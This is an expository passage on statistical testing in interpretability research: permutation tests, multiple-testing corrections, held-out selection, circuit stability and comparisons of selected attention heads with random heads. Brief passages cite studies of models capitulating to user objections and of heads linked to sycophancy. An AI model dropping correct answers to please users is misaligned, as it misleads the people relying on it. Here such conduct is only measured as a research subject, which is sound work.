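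In *BERTology Meets Biology*, Vig, Madani and colleagues (2020) shuffled the attention weights of language models trained on proteins, where the tokens are amino acids. For example, weights of (0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.4, 0.0) might become (0.2, 0.0, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1). They had first tried models with random parameters and models trained on scrambled sequences, but neither produced any weights above their threshold of 0.3, so there was nothing to compare. In one trained model, about 45% of the best head's weights above 0.3 linked amino acids that are close together in the folded protein, compared with only 1.3% of all pairs.

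Their results also show why the top head has to be chosen again after shuffling. Aspartic acid makes up 5.8% of the amino acids in the data. The head most focused on it gave it 79.9% of its attention. After shuffling, the top head still gave it 10.7%, probably because it was the highest of many. For glutamine, the top head in the real model reached only 7.1%, less than the top head after shuffling, which a comparison with the background frequency alone would not have shown.

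Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) apply the test to single prompts in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*. They place an instruction, such as to answer as someone afraid of marriage, before a question and test whether a later token attends unusually strongly to the instruction. They permute the attention weights 500 times and use a significance level of 0.01. They leave out the first token, which attracts attention regardless of its content, and the later token's attention to itself. They compute the p-value without adding one, so it can be zero.

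The null hypothesis is that positions are exchangeable, which is doubtful for many heads. A head that favours early positions would give a significant result whenever the instruction comes first, regardless of its content. A researcher could test for a response to the content by comparing the instruction with a neutral text of the same length and swapping those two labels within each pair.

Even a convincing result would show only where the head attends, not what it causes. Vig and colleagues call their analyses "purely associative" for this reason. A head's effect also depends on what it reads at those positions and writes to the residual stream, and Li and colleagues measured this separately from the attention pattern. For a representative head on the shuffled letter strings, patching only the attention pattern gave a recovery score of 0.18, where 1 is full recovery, and patching only what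 the head read and wrote gave 0.85. On strings with all the Cs first, the scores were 0.72 and 0.61. The attention pattern can therefore matter a great deal, but only an intervention on the head shows whether it does.

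## Testing many heads and reporting the ones selected

Most studies measure every head in a model and report the ones with the largest effects. Suppose none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads affects a task and each head's mean effect has a standard error of 0.05 logits. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the largest of the 144 estimates averages about 0.13 logits. In a model with 1,600 heads, it averages about 0.17.

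Testing each of the 144 heads at the 5% level would give about seven false positives on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁴⁴, or 99.9%.

### Why a selected head's effect is overstated

Each estimate is the head's true effect plus an error that depends on which prompts the researcher drew. Picking the largest estimate favours heads whose errors are positive. If the true effects vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, the same as the standard error, the estimates have a standard deviation of √(0.05² + 0.05²) = 0.071, and the largest averages 0.19. On new prompts the same head would average only 0.09, because half of the variance in the estimates is error. If the true effects had a standard deviation of 0.20, the largest estimate would overstate the head's effect by only 6% on average.

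Bootstrapping the selected head on the same prompts does not remove this bias, because the interval is centred on the inflated estimate. When no head has an effect, the selected head's 95% interval is typically 0.13 ± 0.10, or 0.03 to 0.23, and it lies entirely above zero in 97% of such experiments.

Repeating the selection in every resample helps only a little. Resampling adds its own error, so the largest effect in a resample averages about 0.19, compared with 0.13 in the original data. Subtracting this 0.06 difference as an estimate of the bias would remove only about two-fifths of the bias.

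### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg

Corrections for multiple tests control one of two error rates. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive among all the tests. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the heads declared significant, with the share counted as zero if no heads are declared significant.

Bonferroni's method controls the family-wise rate by comparing each p-value with α/m, where α is the error rate the researcher accepts and m is the number of tests. The chance of any false positive is at most the sum of the separate chances, so it is at most α however the tests are correlated. Holm's method gives the same guarantee and never finds fewer heads. It compares the smallest p-value with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

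The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate. It finds the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is at most kα/m and declares the k heads with the smallest p-values significant.

In this invented example with ten heads and α = 0.05, the four heads not shown have p-values above 0.2:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
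|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0010 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.0052 | 0.0050 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.0058 | 0.0050 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.0120 | 0.0050 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.0200 | 0.0050 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.0400 | 0.0050 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |

Six heads are significant without correction, five with Benjamini-Hochberg, three with Holm and one with Bonferroni. A claim about particular heads needs family-wise control, but controlling the false discovery rate is usually enough for a list of candidates that the researcher will test again.

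The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee assumes independent p-values, as *Adaptive Monte Carlo Multiple Testing via Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) points out, although it also holds under some kinds of positive correlation. The p-values of heads tested on the same prompts are rarely independent. The Benjamini-Yekutieli version allows any correlation, but for m tests it divides every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is 5.6 for 144 heads. *Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training* (2026) studied 588 heads in a video model. Switching to this version shortened every list of specialised heads but did not change either of the paper's main conclusions.

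None of these methods corrects a wrong interpretation. In *The Anxiety of Influence*, Balogh (2026) looked for heads in GPT-2 small that detect whether a word has appeared before. Four heads passed a Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/144 with p-values below 10⁻²⁰. A later control showed that one of them, L3H0, attends to earlier text whether or not the word is in it.

Saha Roy ran the same kind of check on all 1,600 heads of the diagnosis-coding model. At random positions where the model was not choosing a code, each head's effect on a randomly chosen letter should have been irrelevant, but Benjamini-Hochberg at 5% still declared 309 heads positive and 282 negative. These effects were real, because some heads sharpen or flatten the scores of all letters wherever they act. Saha Roy therefore subtracted each head's effect at these positions from its effect on real choices. Testing one half of the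 random positions against the other with this adjusted measure gave no discoveries.

### How many shuffles and prompt pairs a correction needs

With B random shuffles the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), and a two-sided sign-shuffle test on n independent pairs cannot go below 2/2ⁿ. Both must be at most 0.05/m for any single head to pass Bonferroni:

| Heads tested | Threshold | Fewest random shuffles | Fewest independent pairs |
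|---|---|---|---|
| 144 | 0.00035 | 2,879 | 13 |
| 1,600 | 0.000031 | 31,999 | 16 |
| 5,120 | 0.0000098 | 102,399 | 18 |

These minimums are too low for routine use. With 2,879 shuffles, a head passes only if no shuffle matches its effect. A head whose exact p-value is 0.0001, well below the threshold, would fail a quarter of the time. With 28,799 shuffles, a head can have up to nine matches and still pass, so the same head would pass 99.9% of the time. *Adaptive Monte Carlo Multiple Testing via Multi-Armed Bandits* recommends about 100 times as many shuffles per head as there are hypotheses, or 14,400 per head when testing 144 heads. That estimates a p-value of 1/144 to within about 10%, but is less precise near Bonferroni's threshold, which is 20 times smaller.

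Benjamini-Hochberg can work with fewer shuffles if many heads have an effect. With 999 shuffles and 1,600 heads, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, and at least 32 heads must reach it before any can count as significant. *Multiple testing with anytime-valid Monte Carlo p-values* (2024) gives an example from brain imaging with 1,000 permutations and a 1% threshold. If fewer than 10% of the p-values had been small, Benjamini-Hochberg could not have rejected anything.

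Saha Roy found that bootstrap p-values were "too coarse" for such a correction. In a check on pure noise, they gave 13 discoveries when there should have been practically none, probably because some of the p-values were exactly 0. Saha Roy instead used a t-test on the 100 per-trace averages, which can give p-values of any size but relies on the normal approximation far out in the tail, where the approximation is least accurate.

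The number of draws in the null distribution also affected the results of a method that Saha Roy later abandoned. A positive control, which should have passed, did so on 73 of 100 traces with 20 draws but on only 44 with 200.

### Comparing each head with the largest shuffled effect

The maximum-statistic correction, also called the Westfall-Young method, avoids most of this cost and takes the correlation between heads into account. For sign flips it works as follows:

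1. Divide each head's mean effect by its standard error and take the absolute value.
2. Draw one random sign per prompt pair and multiply the whole row by it, so that all heads flip together.
3. Recompute the standardised effects and record only the largest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times. A head's corrected p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1), where k is the number of recorded maxima at least as large as its observed effect.

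If no head has an effect, the method gives a false positive only when the largest observed value exceeds the maxima from the shuffles. *Why the maximum statistic?* (2017) explains that a null distribution built from anything other than the maximum would ignore the chance of a larger value elsewhere. The guarantee also covers heads without an effect when other heads have one, because including the others can only raise the recorded maxima. It requires the rows for the no-effect heads to be jointly symmetric about zero, which extends the sign-shuffle assumption to many heads.

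The invented table with heads A, B and C shows why the effects need standardising. Heads A and C both have a mean of 0.60. Head C's single large effect gives it a mean of at least 0.60 in absolute value in 80 of the 256 sign patterns, so head A's corrected p-value is 80/256 = 0.31 with raw means. Head A's standardised effect is 8.5, while heads B and C cannot exceed 3.4 and 1.2 under any sign pattern. Standardising therefore lowers head A's corrected p-value to 2/256 = 0.008, which equals its uncorrected p-value. A Bonferroni correction would triple the uncorrected value to 0.023.

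Flipping whole rows matters when heads respond to the same prompts. Suppose the 144 heads form 12 groups, and all heads in a group have identical standardised effects in every sample, so there are only 12 different tests. With a standard error of 0.05, an effect would have to exceed 0.143 to pass the maximum-statistic test, compared with 0.179 for Bonferroni. Giving each head its own random signs would remove the correlation within groups and raise the maximum-statistic threshold to about 0.179.

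The method is well established in brain imaging, where researchers test thousands of correlated locations. Nichols and Holmes (2002), in *Nonparametric permutation tests for functional neuroimaging*, present permutation tests as a way to handle many correlated tests with few assumptions.

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, use the same idea with label shuffling. They scored up to 1,920 heads on how well their outputs predicted whether a language model would give up a correct answer when a user objected. They then shuffled the outcomes within each question 200 times, recorded the highest head score from each shuffle, and required a head to exceed the 95th percentile of those scores. A Bonferroni correction for 1,920 heads would have required 38,399 shuffles.

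A threshold based on two hundred shuffles is still rough, since the true error rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 8%. Aamir and Bin Adil also found that a formula-based threshold, which they had used for about thirty layers, rejected real signals when they applied it to hundreds of heads. The shuffled scores had heavier tails than the formula assumed.

### Selecting on some prompts and measuring on others

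Correcting the p-values doesn't change the effect sizes, so the top head's 0.13 is still too large. To get an unbiased estimate, the researcher ranks the heads on one set of prompts (the discovery split) and measures the selected heads on another (the held-out split). The errors in the two splits are independent, so selection does not bias the held-out effect. Huang's 0.412 for the five copying heads is a held-out estimate.

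Aamir and Bin Adil compute each question's split from its identifier, so all prompts built from one question stay together and the split is the same for every model and rerun. A held-out set works only once, because a researcher who sees a disappointing result, changes the ranking method and tests again on the same prompts is using them for selection.

Splitting the prompts reduces statistical power. Suppose one head has a true effect of 0.20, the other 143 have none, and the standard error on all prompts is 0.05. A Bonferroni-corrected test on all prompts detects the head 66% of the time. With two equal halves, the standard error in each is 0.071. The head ranks first in the discovery half 57% of the time and is then significant in the held-out half 81% of the time, so this method detects it only 46% of the time. The maximum-statistic test on all prompts is therefore better for finding which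 heads have an effect, while a held-out split is better for measuring the size of an effect.

The result of a single split depends on which prompts land in each half. A researcher can split the prompts many times, each time selecting a head on one half and measuring its effect on the other, and then average the held-out effects. This average describes the selection procedure rather than any one head, because each split may select a different head. The p-values from the splits are not independent, but doubling their median gives a valid combined p-value. The doubled median is at most α only if at least half of the splits have p ≤ α/2. If no head has an effect, the expected fraction of such splits is at most α/2, so the probability that the fraction reaches one half is at most α.

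Saha Roy checked the selection itself by randomly splitting the 94 patients in half 200 times and ranking all 1,600 heads on each half. In the median split, the two halves shared 35 to 38 of their top 40 heads, depending on the type of choice and the prompt, compared with one expected by chance. They shared all of their top eight except in one case, where the table has seven and the text has eight.

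Selection worked much less well with little data. In an earlier analysis, Saha Roy selected heads separately for each trace, from a median of 19 choices. For the typical trace, Benjamini-Hochberg selected no heads, and the sets from its two halves shared no heads.

### How stable selected circuits are

Méloux and colleagues measured the stability of whole circuits found with EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients). EAP-IG estimates the effect of changing each edge without a separate model run for each one. It multiplies the difference between the edge's clean and changed values by the metric's gradient, averaged over several steps between the two inputs. The software then averages these scores over prompts and keeps the most important edges as the circuit.

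The researchers made 100 bootstrap datasets for each model and task and ran the whole search on each. They compared every two circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in either circuit. Two circuits of 20 edges with 15 in common have an index of 15/25 = 0.6. They also repeated the search on newly generated datasets and on paraphrased prompts. The tasks were indirect-object identification, subject-verb agreement and "greater-than", in which the model completes a range of years with a later year. These are the mean indices:

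| Task | Model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Indirect object | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Indirect object | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Subject-verb | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
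| Subject-verb | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Subject-verb | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |

The overall averages are 0.561 for the bootstrap, 0.790 for new datasets and 0.799 for paraphrases. At 0.561, two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their edges.

Méloux and colleagues conclude that individual edges depend heavily on the sample, while the general mechanism is more robust. But the gap between the bootstrap and new datasets is surprising. If all datasets have n prompts, an edge's average score should differ about as much between two bootstrap resamples as between two new datasets, with a variance of roughly 2s²/n. The circuits for Llama-3.2-1B on the indirect-object task also differed in quality, disagreeing with the full model on 66% of prompts under the bootstrap and 15% with new datasets. The two sets of runs may therefore have differed in something else,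 such as the number of prompts, and the bootstrap figures may overstate the instability that comes from sampling.

They recommend reporting the mean Jaccard index across at least 100 bootstrap resamples and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Only GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement meets this standard. For single heads, the equivalent is to rerun the ranking in every resample and report how often each selected head stays in the top five. A high rate shows only that the procedure is repeatable, which would also be true of one that always picked the heads with the largest outputs.

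### Choices the researcher could have made differently

Researchers can also select the metric, the replacement value, the cut-off and the number of heads. Méloux and colleagues varied several such settings at once for GPT-2 small on the greater-than task and obtained 330 circuits. Of the model's 32,491 edges, 464 appeared in at least one circuit. Their list of the most frequent edges shows only four that appeared in more than 80% of the circuits, although a figure caption gives seven.

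A permutation test can allow for such choices if the researcher lists the alternatives and gives every shuffle the same freedom. Bektursun (2026), in *Borrowed Geometry*, did this for 192 heads of the language model Gemma 4 31B. Bektursun scored each head on how strongly it attends to matching words in English sentences, and separately measured the damage from zeroing it in tasks without language, such as copying strings of bits. Four heads that were among the two most damaging for some task also ranked in the top 38 for word matching. The chance that four randomly chosen heads would all rank in the top 38 is

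(38 × 37 × 36 × 35) / (192 × 191 × 190 × 189) = 0.0013

Bektursun then shuffled the attention scores across heads 10,000 times. Allowing cut-offs of 30, 38 or 50 raised the p-value to 0.0037. Allowing two other attention scores as well raised it to 0.0133, ten times the original value.

Five heads had ranked first or second for damage in some task, but the calculation still covers only the four that passed and leaves out the fifth, which ranked 114th for word matching. Bektursun also gives a probability of 0.006 that at least four of the five would pass. With a cut-off of 50, the same formula gives 0.017, and choosing the best of three scores could raise that to about 0.05, which would make the evidence borderline.

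Researchers also have to choose which tests to correct together. A study that tests 144 heads with three metrics and two kinds of ablation has run 864 tests, and correcting for 144 covers only one combination of metric and ablation. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026), which examines claims about what heads do, applies Benjamini-Hochberg within each family of tests and acknowledges that its older head-transfer results are not fully corrected.

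No calculation can include alternatives that the researcher forgot or never wrote down. The safest remedy is to settle the whole procedure first, then apply it to new data or a new model. In the video-model study, the researchers settled their rule for specialised heads after seeing the results for a 760-million-parameter model, then applied it unchanged to a one-billion-parameter model. Only the results for the larger model therefore test the rule.

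## Comparing the selected heads with random heads

Resampling prompts shows how much the effect of a given set of heads depends on the prompts. A comparison with random heads keeps the prompts fixed and varies the heads to estimate how many other sets would have an effect at least as large. The null hypothesis is that the researcher's selection was no better than picking heads at random.

### Drawing and matching the random sets

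1. Fix the selected set, the intervention, the test prompts and the statistic.
2. State the pool of heads to draw from and the properties that each random set must share with the selected one.
3. Draw B random sets, with no head twice in the same set.
4. Intervene on each set in the same way and on the same prompts.
5. Count the k random sets whose statistic is at least as large as the selected set's. The one-sided p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1).

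A small pool of heads limits the evidence, however many random draws a researcher makes. For example, if one head in GPT-2 small has a larger effect than the 11 others in its layer, 1,000 draws from those 11 give p = 0.001, even though a head picked at random from the layer would rank first one time in 12. When there are few possible sets, it is better to measure them all and report the selected set's rank.

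Each kind of matching removes one uninteresting explanation for a large effect:

| Random sets share | Explanation ruled out | Example of what remains |
|---|---|---|
| Number of heads | Removing more heads does more damage | The selected heads sit in influential layers |
| Number of heads in each layer | Heads at this depth matter more | The selected heads write larger vectors |
| Size of output | Heads that write more disturb the model more | The heads matter for every task |
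| Attention to the relevant tokens | Any head that attends there would do | The heads differ in what they copy from there |

The depth of the heads can make a large difference to this comparison. Saha Roy's top 40 heads for choosing the first letter of a diagnosis code include none from the first 12 of the model's 40 layers and 24 from layers 24 to 31. A uniform draw of 40 heads would include about 12 from the first range and 8 from the second. The random sets in that study match the selected ones only in number, so their effects may be weaker partly because they include so many early heads.

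Matching can also be too strict. If a head has its effect because it writes a large vector, comparing it only with heads whose outputs are equally large does not show how unusual it is in the model as a whole, so researchers should report the unmatched comparison as well.

### Huang's five copying heads

Three of Huang's five selected heads are in layer 0, one is in layer 1 and one is in layer 11. Each layer-matched set therefore has three of the nine unselected heads in layer 0 and one unselected head from each of layers 1 and 11. Huang draws the three layer-0 heads together because choosing a substitute for each selected head separately could put the same head in a set twice.

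The selected heads had a held-out effect of 0.412 nats, while random sets from the whole model averaged 0.029 and layer-matched random sets averaged 0.051. None of the 1,000 draws of either kind reached 0.412, so p = 0.001 in both comparisons. A larger run with 500 examples and a run on DistilGPT2 gave the same p-values.

The layer-matched sets have a higher mean than the unmatched sets but a lower 95th percentile, 0.098 against 0.113. This is possible because the unmatched draws can include the selected heads, and about 16% of them contain at least one. The effects of all 144 heads add up to about 144 × 0.029 = 4.2 nats, and the five selected heads account for 2.1 of that. The other 139 heads average about 0.015. The layer-matched mean of 0.051 is more than three times as high, so depth matters, but it explains only about an eighth of the selected heads' effect.

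The rankings of all 144 heads on the selection prompts and the held-out prompts had a correlation of 0.974. With a ranking that stable, the top five heads are almost certain to beat random sets, so the low p-value is unsurprising. The test confirms that the ranking was not an accident of the prompts. It doesn't show that the five heads are a distinct kind of component, because the top five would pass in any model whose heads differ consistently.

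### Adding up single heads or removing them together

Huang measured each head's effect once, stored the 144 numbers, and built every random set by averaging five of them. This requires no further runs of the model, but the average of single-head effects can be very different from the effect of removing the whole set. In these invented cases, two heads are responsible for a logit difference of 2:

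| Arrangement | Remove A | Remove B | Sum | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either head can do the job alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Head A passes its result to head B | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Huang treats the selected and random sets alike, so the comparison is fair, but it measures the effect of the average head in a set, not the effect of removing all five together. To support a claim about the whole set, the researcher has to remove all its heads at once and do the same for every random set.

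Saha Roy compared selected heads with random heads in sets of up to 100, measuring the margin between the score of the letter the model wrote and the combined score of its competitors. Replacing the top eight heads' outputs with their averages removed 62% of the margin in the median case, compared with 0% for eight random heads. Replacing the top 40 removed 124%, so the model came to prefer another letter, while replacing 40 random heads removed 4%.

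### Matching on output size

Pandey selected heads by the length of the difference they write to the residual stream. A head with a large output matrix W_O tends to score high on this measure and might also disturb the model more when a researcher intervenes on it. Pandey therefore compared the selected heads with random heads whose output matrices have the same norm. The text calls the intervention patching, while the table's caption describes it as zeroing. These are the changes in logit difference:

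| Model | Heads | Selected | Norm-matched | Matched only in number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 | +3.91 | +0.61 | +0.22 |
| Mistral-7B | 24 | +0.45 | +0.31 | +0.01 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25 | −1.64 | −0.01 | −0.15 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 23 | +8.47 | +2.98 | +0.73 |
| Phi-4 | 16 | +0.99 | −0.56 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51 | +4.60 | +0.17 | +0.03 |

In Mistral-7B, the selected heads look 45 times as influential as random heads matched only in number. But their margin over norm-matched heads is only 0.15, and the norm-matched heads reproduce about 70% of the effect. The table gives no interval for this margin and no spread across random sets, so the margin might be due to which random heads were drawn. Pandey concludes that the control rules out output size as the cause, which is reasonable for Gemma and Llama but not for Mistral.

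The norm of W_O is also an imperfect measure of output size. Doubling a head's value matrix and halving its output matrix halves this norm but leaves the head's output unchanged. Matching heads on the average norm of their output vectors on the test prompts would avoid this problem.

### Twenty draws, and head sets that did not pass

Several studies have looked for the attention heads that find the relevant part of an image when a vision-language model answers a question about it. To test these heads, researchers either mask the image from them and check whether the answer gets worse, or steer them by forcing their attention onto one region and check whether the answer changes to match that region.

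*What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (Kadir and Sonntag, 2026) applied both checks to 12 sets of 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B. Each set came from ranking heads by their attention to the target region. The rankings differed in question type, image collection and which tokens' attention counted, and some followed the methods of two published studies.

Each selected set had 20 layer-matched random sets as controls, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/21 = 0.048. That would pass a 5% test for one set, but Holm's correction for 12 sets requires the smallest p-value to be at most 0.05/12 = 0.0042. No result could have passed with 20 random sets, and at least 239 are needed. Kadir and Sonntag drew 250 for two of the selected sets. For both, no random set had an effect at least as large as the selected set's, which gives a p-value of 1/251 = 0.0040, or 0.048 after correction, and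 a selected set would have failed if even one random set had.

Masking these two sets lowered the probability of the right answer by 0.116 and 0.126, after subtracting the change on unrelated images. For the random sets, the drop averaged about zero, with a standard deviation of 0.007. All four sets from rankings that used attention from the question's words beat their 20 controls. The four from rankings that used the last token before the answer did not, with p-values from 0.38 to 1.00. These four include the sets chosen with the recipe from *Gaze Heads*, one of the published studies, on both image collections.

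No selected set passed the steering check, with p-values from 0.14 to 1.00. The score is the probability of the right answer when the heads attend to the right picture, minus its probability when they attend to a wrong one. Individual random sets scored from −0.34 to 0.84. According to Kadir and Sonntag, both published studies had used only one random set as their baseline, and with such a spread one draw can make the same heads look excellent or useless. The failure may be specific to strong steering. In a pilot with much weaker steering, one selected set scored 0.87 while five random sets averaged −0.10, although five draws cannot give a p-value below 1/6.

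The steering scores also show why a selected set should be compared with the range of individual random sets, which Huang reports, rather than with a confidence interval for their average. One selected set scored 0.148, with an interval of 0.114 to 0.183 for other test questions. Its 20 random sets averaged 0.147, with an interval of 0.024 to 0.271 for that average. The half-width of 0.124 equals 2.09 × SD/√20, so the individual random sets have a standard deviation of about 0.26. A selected set with a score of 0.35 would be well outside the interval for the average, but about one random set in five would score higher.

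A set's rank among random sets does not measure the size of its effect. In another masking test, Kadir and Sonntag compared each set with 100 random sets. One of the last-token sets had an effect of 0.001, where the maximum was 0.716, but it still ranked above all 100 random sets because their effects varied even less.

They also drew random heads that attend to the image about as much as the selected heads, matching them by quintile of image attention within each layer. The masking results hardly changed. Quintiles are a coarse match, so they ran a more convincing check by masking the image from the 100 heads that attend to it most. The effect was −0.002, so attending to the image does not by itself make a head necessary.

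Selected heads can also have a smaller effect than random ones. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, removing the heads that respond to the abstract structure of a problem reduced a model's agreement with human answers less than removing random heads did. A one-sided test for large effects would give a p-value near 1. The study drew only five random sets of each size, so a rank test for unusually small effects could not have established the result either.

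### How much two lists of heads overlap by chance

Sometimes the question is whether two tasks use the same heads. Suppose a researcher lists the top K of N heads for each task. If the lists are unrelated, each head on the first has a probability of K/N of being on the second. There are K such heads, so the expected overlap is

K × K/N = K²/N

For Gemma-2-2B, with K = 15 and N = 208, this is 225/208 = 1.08. Pandey found 13 heads in common between the lists for sycophancy and for false statements. The probability of x shared heads is

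C(K, x) × C(N − K, K − x) / C(N, K)

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from n. Adding this up for 13, 14 and 15 gives about 7 × 10⁻¹⁷.

Pandey sets K to the square root of N, rounded up, so the overlap expected by chance stays near 1 in models of any size. The largest possible ratio of observed to expected overlap is then about √N, which grows with the model. Llama-3.1-70B shares 57 of 72 heads, or 56 times the overlap expected by chance. Gemma shares a larger fraction, 13 of 15, but its ratio is only 12. Pandey therefore reports the fraction as well as the ratio.

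The formula assumes that every head is equally likely to make each list. If a few layers contain most of the high-scoring heads for both tasks, the expected overlap is higher than the formula gives, even when the rankings within each layer are unrelated. The expected overlap is then the sum over layers of a_l × b_l / n_l, where n_l is the number of heads in layer l, and a_l and b_l are the numbers of those heads on the two lists. Gemma-2-2B has eight heads per layer. If both lists took three heads from each of the same five layers, the expected overlap by chance would be 5 × (3 × 3/8) = 5.6 heads instead of 1.08.

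Pandey controls for clustering in layers by shuffling head identities within each layer, which preserves the number of high-scoring heads per layer. With 10,000 shuffles, the observed overlap remained significant at p < 10⁻⁴ in all eight models tested, so this clustering does not explain the overlap.

Comparing with another task also accounts for heads that appear on both lists because their outputs are large or variable. When Pandey replaced one task with a similar one that did not involve judging correctness, Gemma's overlap fell from 13 to 5, so 5 is a fairer baseline than 1.

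The overlap also depends on how the researcher ranks the heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, ranking by output difference gave 21 shared heads out of 32, but ranking by activation patching gave only 3 out of 15. Pandey's table lists the second overlap as 2.8 times chance, but the overlap expected by chance is K²/N = 225/1,024 = 0.22 heads, so 3 is nearly 14 times chance. When the expected overlap is this small, two lists can share many times more heads than expected and still mostly differ.

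### When the selected heads cannot lose

Suppose a researcher ranks 144 heads by a score, takes the top four, and tests whether their mean score is higher than that of random groups of four. No other group can have a higher mean, so without ties the exact p-value is one divided by the number of possible groups, whatever the data. There are C(144, 4) = 17,178,876 groups of four, which gives a p-value of about 6 × 10⁻⁸. If the scores are noise with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.05, the top four average about 0.11, while the means of random groups have a standard deviation of 0.025. The selected group's mean is then more than four standard deviations above zero, although no head has any effect.

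One of Balogh's tests has this form and concerns heads that detect repeated words, which Balogh calls "Bloom filter" heads after a data structure for checking whether an item is in a set. Balogh chose them mainly by selectivity, the attention from a repeated word to its first occurrence divided by the attention between unrelated positions. The four heads that met the criteria were also the four most selective in GPT-2 small. Balogh then compared their mean selectivity with that of 10,000 random groups of four heads, found none as high, and reported p < 10⁻⁴.

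Balogh also reports p < 10⁻⁷ from a rank test on the same scores. When four heads all score above the other 140, this test gives exactly the 6 × 10⁻⁸ calculated above, so the top four on any score would have had this p-value. Neither test could have ruled out L3H0, as Balogh's later control did. The gap in the scores is more informative. The fourth head had a selectivity of 51 and the fifth only 2.7, a difference that noise would rarely produce.

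Testing the heads on new data removes part of the circularity. On 761 passages from Wikipedia articles, the four heads had selectivities between 15 and 54, while other heads from the same layers averaged 0.6, so the attention pattern is not limited to the constructed sentences. However, this test uses the same score, and L3H0 passed again with 15.4.

Balogh also ran a test that could contradict the idea that the four selected heads mainly detect repetition. If they do, replacing their outputs with their averages should raise perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts text, more on sentences with repeated words than on sentences without them. Perplexity instead rose by 9.3% on sentences with repetition and by 13.0% on those without, a difference of −3.7 percentage points. For ten layer-matched random selections of heads, the difference averaged −0.5 points, with a reported spread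 of 1.7. The selected heads affect the model's predictions, but not more on sentences with repeated words, so Balogh describes their role as broader than detecting repetition.

### Calibrating at positions where nothing is decided

Some heads affect the output almost everywhere, so they will beat random heads in any task. A researcher who wants to know which heads produce a particular decision therefore needs another control. For example, in Saha Roy's results for the first letter of a diagnosis code, removing the 100 top-ranked heads destroyed 1.60 of the model's margin, removing the 100 bottom-ranked heads destroyed 1.57, and removing 100 random heads destroyed only 0.09.

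Such general effects are the reason why 309 heads tested positive and 282 negative at positions in ordinary prose, where the "target" was a random letter. Saha Roy therefore ranks heads by

effect at real decisions − effect at positions where nothing is decided

In an invented example, head X has an effect of 0.50 at real decisions and 0.45 elsewhere, while head Y has effects of 0.30 and 0.02. Head X has the larger raw effect, but subtracting the effect elsewhere leaves it with a score of 0.05, compared with 0.28 for head Y. An influential head can therefore rank near the bottom, because a large effect elsewhere lowers its score.

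Saha Roy tested one half of the no-decision positions against the other and made no discoveries, but this shows only that the subtraction works when the two sets of positions are alike. At a real decision, the letter the model writes usually has the highest score, while the random letter used at a no-decision position usually scores below the top letter. Removing a head that increases all score differences between letters therefore lowers the margin at a real decision and raises it at a no-decision position. The general effect is then negative, and subtracting it makes the head look more specific to the decision than it is.

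Copying the heads' outputs into another context avoids this weakness, because a head that only sharpens scores would strengthen whichever letter already scored highest there. Saha Roy copied the outputs into the model's run on a different patient's notes, for which it had chosen another letter. The top eight heads restored 0.67 of the original choice, and eight random heads restored none of it. With 100 heads, the top-ranked set restored 0.96. The bottom-ranked set, which had been almost as damaging to remove, pushed the model further away from the original choice (−0.33).

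## Comparing connections between heads with random pairs of heads

A set of heads can have a larger effect than random sets even if no head in it passes information to another, because each may act on the output separately. To claim that one head feeds into another, a researcher has to measure the connection between them, called an edge, and compare it with the connections between other heads. Here, "pair" means two heads, not two prompts.

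### Path patching for one edge

A head's input is the sum of everything that earlier components wrote to the residual stream, so a researcher can change one earlier head's share of it and leave the rest alone. This is path patching. For a sender s and a receiver r in a later layer, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and on the changed prompt, and store the output of every head.
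2. Take the receiver's clean input x_r, subtract the sender's clean output a_s, and add the sender's output from the changed prompt, ã_s. The new input is x_r − a_s + ã_s.
3. Compute what the receiver would write with this input.
4. Run the clean prompt again with that output in place of the receiver's own, and let all later layers respond.

The drop in logit difference is the edge effect for that prompt pair. In the John-and-Mary example, the clean logit difference is 3.34, so if it falls to 2.94, the edge effect is 0.40. Replacing the sender's output everywhere might lower the logit difference by 1.20, because the sender also writes to other heads and directly to the output. The edge effect excludes influence that reaches the receiver through a third head, since everything else in x_r keeps its clean value.

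Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, extends the second step to any number of edges by giving each one a gate z, equal to 1 if the edge is intact and 0 if it is removed:

x_r = Σ_w [z_w a_w + (1 − z_w) ã_w]

The sum runs over all components w that come before the receiver. A removed edge carries the value from the changed prompt instead of zero.

### How many edges there are

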